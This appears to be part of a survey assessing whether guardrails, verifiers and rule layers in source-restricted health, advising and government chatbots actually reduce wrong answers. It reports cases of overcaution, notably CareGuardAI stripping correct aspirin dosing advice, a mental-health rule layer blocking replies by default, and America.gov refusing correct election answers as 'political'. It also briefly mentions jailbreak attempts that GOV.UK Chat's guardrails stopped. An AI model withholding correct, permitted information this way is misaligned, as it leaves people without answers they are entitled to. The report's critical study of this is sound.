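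A citation requirement is a weak check. *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (2026), which describes the same researchers' assistant for finding maternal and child health resources, states that naming a source makes an answer traceable but does not guarantee that it is correct. That assistant does not compare claims with its sources, and its published test covers five functions, such as returning the emergency message when it should.

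### Why 98.9% is not an accuracy figure

Carolina Guide had a retrieval success rate of 98.9%. A university adviser rated the top ten passages retrieved for each of 90 questions from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (highly relevant). A search counted as successful if at least one passage scored 2 or more, which happened for 89 questions. Only 12 questions (13.3%) had a passage that scored 3.

Torkian and Zhou report no correctness score for the answers to the 90 questions, and a system that finds a relevant passage can still answer incorrectly. They developed the questions while tuning the system, although 40 later questions gave similar results. Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, but the design they describe uses GPT-4 Turbo to write answers.

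In a test of a campus assistant at Korea University, strong retrieval did not ensure correct, grounded answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *hoBIT*, wrote 1,800 questions for which the right answer depends on the student's department, year of admission or type of degree. When the assistant had these details from the start, its search had a recall of 98% within the top ten passages, but its answers averaged only 0.68 out of 1 for being both correct and grounded. Two LLMs gave these scores, and one of them had also written the answers.

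The study also isolates the effect of better searching, because every version used the same model to write answers. An ordinary search by meaning, without the student's details, had a recall of 5% and led to an average score of 0.29. When the assistant asked for missing details and searched only the rules that applied to that student, recall rose to 78% and the average score to 0.63. Asking about campus in the same way might have prevented Carolina Guide's mistake over Aiken.

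### JAMN Bot

JAMN Bot, the assistant in *Unjamming Deferrals*, answers questions about postponing exams. Before drafting an answer, it uses simple text patterns to block malicious requests and refuses to answer if no passage has a similarity of at least 0.3 to the question.

In a test of JAMN Bot with 43 questions, the text patterns blocked all four openly malicious ones. The similarity threshold never caused a refusal. The lowest similarity was 0.505, so every question that got past the text patterns came with six passages from a collection of only ten, even if none of them held the answer. The test therefore provides no evidence that JAMN Bot refuses when the search finds too little, as it is designed to do.

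Supplying six passages every time may even encourage wrong answers. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, Li and Iwata (2026) tested an assistant built on a small Japanese model and the syllabuses of 97 courses. They asked it 25 out-of-scope questions, and it generally refused fewer of them as it received more passages. They suggest that passages superficially related to the question make the model more likely to produce a plausible answer.

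A fact-checking layer would not have solved JAMN Bot's main problem either. On exam deferrals, its best subject, human raters gave its answers the full 2 points for groundedness but an average of only 1.37 for correctness. A verifier that checked only whether the documents supported an answer could have passed all of them.

The study mainly compares language models. Seven models received the same passages, and GPT-5.4 scored their answers for groundedness and correctness. Average scores ranged from 1.17 to 1.83 out of 2. The researchers did not test a version without either safeguard.

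### CareGuardAI

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering patients' medical questions. A small model called the controller sorts each question by risk, checks for factors such as pregnancy, and can ask the patient follow-up questions. It then gives GPT-4o-mini instructions for drafting the answer, such as not to prescribe.

Two scorers built on Llama 3.1 8B rate the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for hallucination. The system releases the draft if both ratings are 2 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini rewrites it up to three times, and the system blocks it if it still fails. The pipeline has no approved sources to check against, so the hallucination scorer relies on what its model learned in training.

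Nasarian and colleagues report that 99.5% of their system's answers to 200 questions from MedHallu, a benchmark of medical hallucinations, were "deployable", compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini alone. An answer counts as deployable if the system's own scoring components give it 2 or lower on both ratings, which is also the rule for releasing it. The system released 199 answers and blocked one, so 99.5% is the share of questions it answered. If the components had rated every draft 1, the figure would have been 100%.

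The share of those 199 answers that contained an error is unknown. In a separate test on MedHallu, which gives one true and one invented answer to each question, the hallucination scorer had an AUC of 0.77. Its F1 at the best cut-off was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for flagging every answer. Nasarian and colleagues note that the scorer was less sensitive to plausible errors, which patients are also the least likely to notice.

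They then removed components one at a time on the same 200 questions.

| Version | Counted as deployable | Rewritten | Blocked | Rated 3 or more for hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No controller | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| No safety scorer | 98.0% | 60.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| No hallucination scorer | 58.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 42.0% |

The controller seems to account for 60 percentage points, but the version without it also did no rewriting. That version blocked 61% of answers immediately, although the system is supposed to try rewriting them first. It also did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, which has no controller either.

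The rewriting figures are also hard to reconcile. The version without the safety scorer rewrote 60.5% of its answers, while the full system rewrote 0.5%. A second scorer makes the release rule stricter, so the full system should have rewritten at least as many. The versions must have differed in more than the removed component, so readers can't tell from the table what each component contributed.

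Even a clean comparison would have measured only how the system's own scorers rated its answers. Without the hallucination scorer in the loop, 42% of the answers got a bad hallucination rating, compared with 0.5% in the full system. This suggests that the system can produce answers that pass its own scorer, but only an independent grader could establish whether they were more accurate.

*VeriSim* (2026) is a better model for such a test, although it tests software that plays a patient. Without a verifier, 24.2% of the simulator's replies contained invented symptoms, compared with 17.8% with a prompted verifier and 6.7% with one that used a medical terminology database. Because the verifier and the simulator shared a base model, the researchers compared the verifier with expert labels on 200 claims. It caught 90% of the fabrications, and 93% of its flags were correct.

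The evidence for CareGuardAI's controller is stronger. GPT-4o-mini answered 466 deliberately risky questions with and without the controller, which reduced the share of answers that broke a safety rule from 19.7% to 2.8%. For requests for prescriptions, the share fell from 57.7% to 11.3%. But these rules mostly forbid diagnosing and prescribing, so an answer can break them and still be true.

In one of the paper's examples, the controller removes correct information. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without the controller, GPT-4o-mini tells her to consult her doctor, and adds that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia but usually advise against high ones. Nasarian and colleagues class this as prescribing. With the controller, the answer omits both details about dosage and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife, even though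 the guidelines cited in the paper recommend aspirin for some high-risk women. The researchers list excessive caution as a limitation, but they did not measure how much correct information the system withholds.

Instructions may work less well at preventing unsafe assumptions about a patient. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), researchers instructed six models not to infer unstated details about a patient's condition. This improved the answers, but the models still made errors on an average of 47.5% of 171 questions.

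### ClinicBot

*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care to answer questions. A language model checks each draft. Every claim must cite a specific recommendation or table row, and every medical threshold must exactly match the retrieved text. If the relevant section of the guideline doesn't contain enough evidence, the chatbot declines to answer.

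The reported accuracy of 96% on 30 questions counts incomplete answers as correct. Only 19 answers (63%) were fully correct, while 10 were incomplete and one was wrong. The true share of fully correct answers could be between 46% and 78%, and the share of wrong ones between about 1% and 17%. Nananukul and Kejriwal say the incomplete answers mostly left out minor details, such as secondary medication options, so it may be reasonable to count them as acceptable.

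Unlike the Japanese cancer study, ClinicBot's test had no comparison of any kind, so it can't show whether the final check prevented any errors.

An example in the paper suggests that the check can miss an important error. A clinician asks about a man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The chatbot retrieves a recommendation that defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 mg/dL, then answers that 130 indicates prediabetes. But 130 is above that range and above the association's diabetes threshold of 126. The answer does recommend a further test. Matching thresholds with the source would not catch this mistake, because the chatbot can copy the range correctly and still misclassify the patient.

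### A rule layer for mental-health replies

An output check can also enforce safety rules without considering whether a reply is true. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tested one for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, whom the paper calls the clinicians, settled four rules:

- A reply to someone in crisis or discussing self-harm must include 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
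- If the person's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- A reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medicine that it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, a reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target.

A correct dose breaks the third rule, while a false statement about the causes of depression breaks none of them.

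To apply the rules, Llama 3.3 70B answers 15 questions about the exchange, such as whether the person mentioned a lethal means. A text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Ordinary software then identifies which rules the reply breaks. If the model cannot determine a fact, the software defaults to the more dangerous possibility, treating unknown distress as high and an unknown sign of crisis as present.

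Lyu and colleagues ran the layer on replies to 500 borderline health prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals. It passed only 56 replies (11.2%) unchanged, added a line recommending professional help to 364, and replaced 80 with a fallback message. In 359 of the 364 cases, it added the line because the model had recorded the person's distress or impairment as "undetermined". Someone who asks a health question may not mention how they feel, and the instructions didn't specify whether the model should record that as "none" or "undetermined".

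Because of the same default, a revision of the layer unexpectedly raised the number of blocked replies from 30 (6%) to 80 (16%). The revision changed the rules and reworded the questions for the model. To find the cause, the researchers applied the new rules to the model's old answers, which changed just one outcome in 500. Applying the old rules to its new answers produced 74 blocks, so the rewording accounted for most of the increase.

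The new wording defined acute distress more narrowly. This made the model less certain about some prompts, and it began to answer "undetermined" where it had previously answered "no". The software counted each "undetermined" as a sign of crisis, so the layer blocked the replies to all 56 affected prompts. These are separate from the 56 prompts that passed unchanged.

Lyu and colleagues recalculated the results under two other defaults:

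| Treatment of undetermined facts | Unchanged | Referral added | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume danger | 56 | 364 | 80 | 0 |
| Assume no danger | 471 | 5 | 24 | 0 |
| Ask a person to review | 51 to 56 | 5 or fewer | 13 | 431 |

Lyu and colleagues showed the two clinicians the drawbacks of the cautious default, along with the alternatives. Both clinicians agreed in August 2026 to keep the default, and one confirmed this in writing in October. Their choice may be reasonable if a missed crisis is far worse than an unnecessary referral. But the researchers have no evidence on whether the default catches crises the other options would miss, and they conclude that the layer is not ready for public use.

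They also compared the layer with an LLM judge that used the same model and rules. On 81 messages where clinicians' labels indicated no missing crisis number, the layer wrongly required one 39 times and the judge 23 times. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations. But in the full sample of 294 conversations, the judge required adding a crisis number to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. The layer can't make that mistake because it uses a text search to find the number.

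### Which tests isolate one layer?

Tests of two maternal-health services in India show how to separate the effects of safety checks. Both measured whether the system recognised emergencies, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of ordinary answers.

In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) replaced a list of danger signs with rules written by clinicians, keeping the model and the translated messages the same. Among 427 messages, the system then caught 123 of 147 emergencies, up from 83. The published scores imply that false alarms also rose, from about 44 to 87 among the other 280 messages. Moving the rules from the prompt into ordinary software made little further difference to accuracy, but it let clinicians trace each decision to a rule.

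In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) recorded which check made each decision. Their chatbot screens each message before drafting a reply, then checks the draft. In 450 test messages, it escalated 239 of the 270 that needed urgent or same-day care and 24 of the 180 that did not. The first check made 103 of these 263 escalations and the second made 160, so the first check alone would have caught at most 103 of the 270 cases (38%). Similar records could have shown which of Carolina Guide's checks stopped its 12 unsafe requests.

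Among the safeguards that these tests of assistants isolate, only Carolina Guide's citation requirement is meant to reduce unsupported statements.

| Test | What changed or was recorded | What the test can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina Guide, citations | Number of citations required | The citation requirement, with 20 reviewed answers per setting |
| Carolina Guide, unsafe questions | Nothing | Only the whole system's performance |
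| hoBIT | Search method | Better searching |
| JAMN Bot | Language model | Choice of model, not the safeguards |
| CareGuardAI, 466 risky questions | Controller on or off | The controller's effect on safety violations |
| CareGuardAI, 200 medical questions | Several things at once | No single component |
| ClinicBot | Nothing | Only the whole system's performance |
| Mental-health rule layer | Rules, question wording and default | Each one's effect on blocking |
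| Indian emergency triage (Jagga and colleagues) | Danger signs or written rules | The written rules |
| MATRI | Which check made each escalation | Checks before and after drafting |

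## How often are assistants in public use still wrong?

Tests of Carolina Guide and ClinicBot used a few dozen prepared questions each. An assistant in public use receives thousands that nobody planned for, and its operator usually decides which error rates to publish. The most detailed figures come from GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant. By early 2026, about one in ten of its answers still fell short of its developers' accuracy standard, though many of those answers were incomplete rather than false.

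### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The assistant answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK and links to the pages it used. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, a language model first sorts each message by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question the guidance can answer, and chooses how to respond. One guardrail blocks inappropriate messages before the assistant drafts a reply, and another checks the draft.

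The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK app. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions.

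If the 90% refers to delivered answers, out of 100 in-scope questions about 79 receive an accurate answer, 9 receive one that falls short, and 12 receive none. Some of those 12 may be questions the guidance doesn't cover, and others could be false refusals. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased the question, so GDS had the assistant ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

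The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the assistant to the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes performance in those seven weeks as level with the recent pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. If accuracy was the same as in the pilot, and all 15,000 questions were in scope, about 1,300 answers did not meet the pilot's accuracy standard.

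GDS does not say how many answers the 90% is based on. In the app pilot, its team reviewed the responses to 1,338 in-scope questions, of which roughly 1,180 received an answer. If the 90% is based on those answers, the sampling margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. In that case, what the reviewers counted as accurate matters much more than the sample size.

### What GDS counts as accurate

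Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers. They rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards GDS applies to its published content. When an answer fails, it is often because the assistant answered only part of the question. The share of answers containing a false statement should therefore be below 10%, but GDS has not published separate figures for false and incomplete answers.

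Some of the incomplete answers are deliberate. When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the assistant is designed to give a partial one and point the user to the closest guidance. These replies probably raise the answer rate and lower the accuracy figure.

During development, GDS assessed each new version against six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content.
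- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK sources confirm every fact.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the assistant performs and answers consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** the assistant avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government.

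Groundedness and factual accuracy both use GOV.UK as the reference, so an outdated statement on the site could satisfy both criteria.

GDS also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it does not name those assistants or give their scores. The grading standard may favour GOV.UK Chat, because its developers instruct it to follow GOV.UK guidance and the consumer assistants have no such instruction.

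User surveys are a poor substitute for these grades. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports a pilot in which nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Yet GDS judged the answers not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK and found a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. In the later app pilot, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, apparently out of 45 responses. With samples this small, the surveys could have missed a ten-point change in satisfaction, but the early ratings still gave little warning of inaccuracies that expert reviewers could see.

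GDS also found that some early users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The government's guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), now warns that the assistant can hallucinate and tells users to double-check its answers. It also advises them to clear the chat before changing the subject, because the assistant uses earlier messages to interpret new ones and answers more accurately without them.

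### Why accuracy rose

The developers describe changes in five areas. They filtered the source pages to favour authoritative, current guidance, and split each page into sections that keep their headings. They tested several embedding models and added a step that ranks search results partly by document type. They began sorting messages by intent. They rewrote the instructions for drafting answers and put the retrieved passages into a fixed format that includes each page's description and headings. Finally, they built the two guardrails.

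They link the gains in factual accuracy and completeness most directly to the drafting changes, which they say also stopped the assistant from inventing web links. They credit the guardrails with reducing safety risks. They do not publish how much any single change affected accuracy.

The language model changed as well. The 2023 pilot used GPT-3.5 and searched whole pages, some of which were too long for the system to use. The latest version runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and GDS partly credits the rise from 76% to 90% to advances in the underlying models. Better searching and a better model could account for the entire 14-point rise, so it can't be attributed to the safeguards.

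It is also unclear whether the check after drafting looks for unsupported statements. GDS says the check validates responses, and groups it with measures against inappropriate content. Its evidence for the guardrails concerns "jailbreaks", attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply. There were 508 in the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and GDS reports that the guardrails stopped them all. By the rule of three, that would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.6%. But the count can include only attempts that GDS recognised, and the assistant can give a harmless-looking but wrong answer about tax when nobody is trying to trick it.

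The guardrails slow down answers, which take 10.7 seconds on average. People in the tests were more satisfied when answers came faster. GDS is considering showing the start of each answer while the model is still writing the rest. This would require redesigning some of the guardrails, because a check that needs the complete draft could run only after the user had started reading it.

### The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's tests

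Tax was one of the subjects people asked GOV.UK Chat about most after its release. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the British public, asked the assistant a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

| Question | Answer | LITRG's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 in bank interest need to file a tax return? | The threshold for savings income is £10,000, but other factors may require a return | Comprehensive and useful |
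| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | Wrong, because tax can be due |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay the winter fuel payment? | No, followed by advice to check whether income is over the threshold | Partly correct but potentially misleading |

The answer about the house was the most serious error. British tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought the house for £150,000 and it is worth £250,000 when the sister receives it, the owner has a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes without receiving any money. Exemptions may reduce the tax, but an unqualified "no" could leave the owner with an unexpected tax bill.

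A fact-checking layer could catch that error if the search returned the rule on market value. If the search returned only a passage about gifts between spouses, which follow different rules, a strict check would reject the answer as unsupported, but a weaker one might accept it because the answer and the passage both concern gifts to a relative. LITRG couldn't see the retrieved passages, so its test can't show whether the search, the model or the check was at fault.

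The error in the winter fuel answer is harder to catch. People must repay the payment if their total taxable income is over £35,000. The user mentioned a pension of £33,000, and the assistant compared it with the threshold as if it were the user's whole income. Someone with the same pension and £4,000 in rental profit would have an income of £37,000 and would have to repay.

That answer may be fully consistent with the guidance. The threshold is right, £33,000 is below it, and the conclusion follows if the pension is the person's only income. A verifier would have to compare the answer with the question to notice that the user gave a pension figure, while the rule applies to total income. NeMo's fact-checking prompt, described earlier, doesn't include the question. In the bank interest case, the assistant applied the threshold to the right figure because that rule concerns savings income,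 which the user had stated.

The order of the answer matters too. The assistant did advise the user to check whether their income was over the threshold, but only after a confident "no". LITRG is concerned that many people will stop reading at that point. An evaluator could pass the answer because the condition appears somewhere in the text, or fail it because a hurried pensioner might act on the "no" alone. "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" would pass either way.

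LITRG concluded that the assistant was less accurate on LITRG's tax questions than the 90% that GDS reported, but it gave no count or rate and noted that its sample was much smaller. In a test of 20 questions, for example, an assistant with a true accuracy of 90% would get four or more wrong about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% would be weak evidence that its true accuracy was below 90%.

Both findings could also be right, because the 90% is an average across all topics. If tax made up a fifth of the questions and the assistant got 75% of those right, it would still average 90% by getting about 94% of the others right. Separate figures for each topic would be more useful to someone with a tax question.

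### America.gov on health

The US government launched a similar service on 29 September 2026. America.gov uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites, according to The Next Web's *America.gov, the US government’s AI chatbot, contradicted Trump on day one* (2026). The General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it. For now, it only answers questions and links to official pages, but it is due to start taking applications for services such as Medicare and passports in 2027.

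In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and some wrong. A set of 37 questions can reveal errors but gives only a rough error rate. Even if all 37 answers had been correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, and if half were wrong, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. Questions about disputed subjects such as autism are also probably harder than most that the service receives.

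America.gov promises answers only from official sources, which is a weakness when those sources are wrong. Its health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines. KFF Health News (2025) reported in November that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had changed its website to suggest that vaccines cause autism, a claim the outlet called baseless. As with the outdated calendar page, a fact-checking layer would pass an answer that repeated this claim.

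### Correct answers that America.gov withheld

On its first day, America.gov correctly answered several questions on which President Trump has made false claims. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026) reports that the assistant cited the constitutional limit of two presidential terms and said official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the result of the 2020 election. The assistant began to decline some of these questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch event.

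Over the next day, other reporters got conflicting results. The table combines Kinnard and colleagues' account with two later ones, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026).

| Time | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Fraud in the 2020 election | Correct answer | Kinnard and colleagues |
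| 29 September, during the launch event | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refused as "political questions" | Kinnard and colleagues |
| 29 September | Widespread voter fraud in 2020 | Correct answer | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Widespread voter fraud in 2020 | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Whether the US had its worst inflation ever under Biden | Correct answer | The Straits Times |
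| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020 | Refused | Lotz |
| 30 September, a colleague in Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Correct answer | Lotz |
| 30 September, when the article appeared | Who won in 2020 | Correct answer | Lotz |

Refusing these questions lowered the chatbot's answer rate without making it more accurate, because the answers it withheld had been correct. The refusal that Lotz received was also inconsistent. It listed government services and "official information" as topics the chatbot covers, but classed election results as political commentary. A presidential election result is official information, and the answer that the colleague in Arkansas received gave the electoral vote count, 306 to 232. This was therefore a false refusal by the chatbot's own description of its scope.

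An operator could reasonably keep a benefits assistant out of political arguments, but a rule against political commentary is hard to apply when the factual answer to a question is politically sensitive. The chatbot refused to say whether there had been widespread fraud, yet it kept correcting the claim about inflation, which is just as political.

The government did not explain the refusals. The White House said only that it would continue to update America.gov to provide accurate and reliable information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, suggested several harmless causes. The questions might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers them could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok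 might handle them differently. Some users might have received stored answers, which America.gov can reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also thought chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

These explanations predict different patterns. A changed instruction should affect most users from a particular moment, except those still receiving stored answers. Chance should produce mixed results at any time, even when one person repeats the same words. If the models differ, results should depend on which one handled the question, which users can't see. The reporters used different wordings, places and times, so their results fit more than one explanation. The operator's logs could probably show which is right, since they should record which model, instructions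 and stored answers produced each reply.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research databases were among the first to market chatbots confined to approved sources, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations or invented citations. In 2024, a Stanford-led team (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*) put just over 200 legal questions to three of these products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as supporting a statement.

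Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Access to legal sources seems to have helped, but the products also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of any one safeguard.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable. It answered about 65% of the questions accurately, which leaves about 18% with incomplete responses. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, which included refusals and answers without proper support, to more than 60%. Among the other responses, about one in five from Lexis+ AI was a hallucination (17 of every 82), compared with more than two in five from Ask Practical Law AI (17 of fewer than 40).

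Some of the questions contained a deliberate false premise, which would raise the error rates above those in ordinary use. The results also come from products built on the language models of early 2024, and only a repeat of the test could give the rates for current versions.

### Operators' figures, spot checks and audits

GDS can estimate an error rate for ordinary use and trace a mistake to its cause, which outsiders can't do, because it has the questions people really ask, the passages the search returned for each one, and a record of which guardrail acted. But it also chooses the grading standard and decides which results to publish. Readers can't check the 90% figure or convert it to another definition because they don't have the graded answers, the split between false and incomplete ones, or the figures for each topic.

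Spot checks such as LITRG's can show that a particular error happened on a particular date, and so that the safeguards let that kind of error through. A tax specialist may also notice a missing condition that a general reviewer would overlook. These checks don't measure how common an error is, because testers tend to choose questions they expect to be difficult and report the answers that seem most instructive. Results can also go out of date within hours, as they did at America.gov.

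A systematic audit puts the same set of questions to every product and grades the answers by written rules. It is the best of the three for comparing products, but its questions may differ from those of ordinary users. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five general-purpose chatbots in February 2025. The researchers asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects, including cancer, vaccines and athletic performance, for a total of 250 answers. They deliberately chose subjects prone to misinformation.

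With a sample of that size, the margin of error around a result of 50% is about six percentage points if the answers are independent, so sampling error can't explain why half the answers were problematic. The choice of subjects might explain part of it. Comparing the 50% with GDS's 10% doesn't show that restricting a chatbot to official guidance prevents four fifths of the errors, because the two tests differed in their chatbots, questions, dates and definitions of a bad answer.

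| Evidence | Questions | Rate for ordinary use | Comparison between products | Cause of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS's figures | From users in the pilots | Yes, by GDS's own standard | Claimed, without published scores | Yes, from internal records |
| LITRG's tests | Common tax questions chosen by specialists | No | No | No |
| Gounder's test | 37 on health | No | No | No |
| Audit of legal research tools | Just over 200, some with false premises | No | Yes | Partly, by comparing answers with their citations |
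| Audit described by BMJ Group | 50 for each of five chatbots | No | Yes | No |
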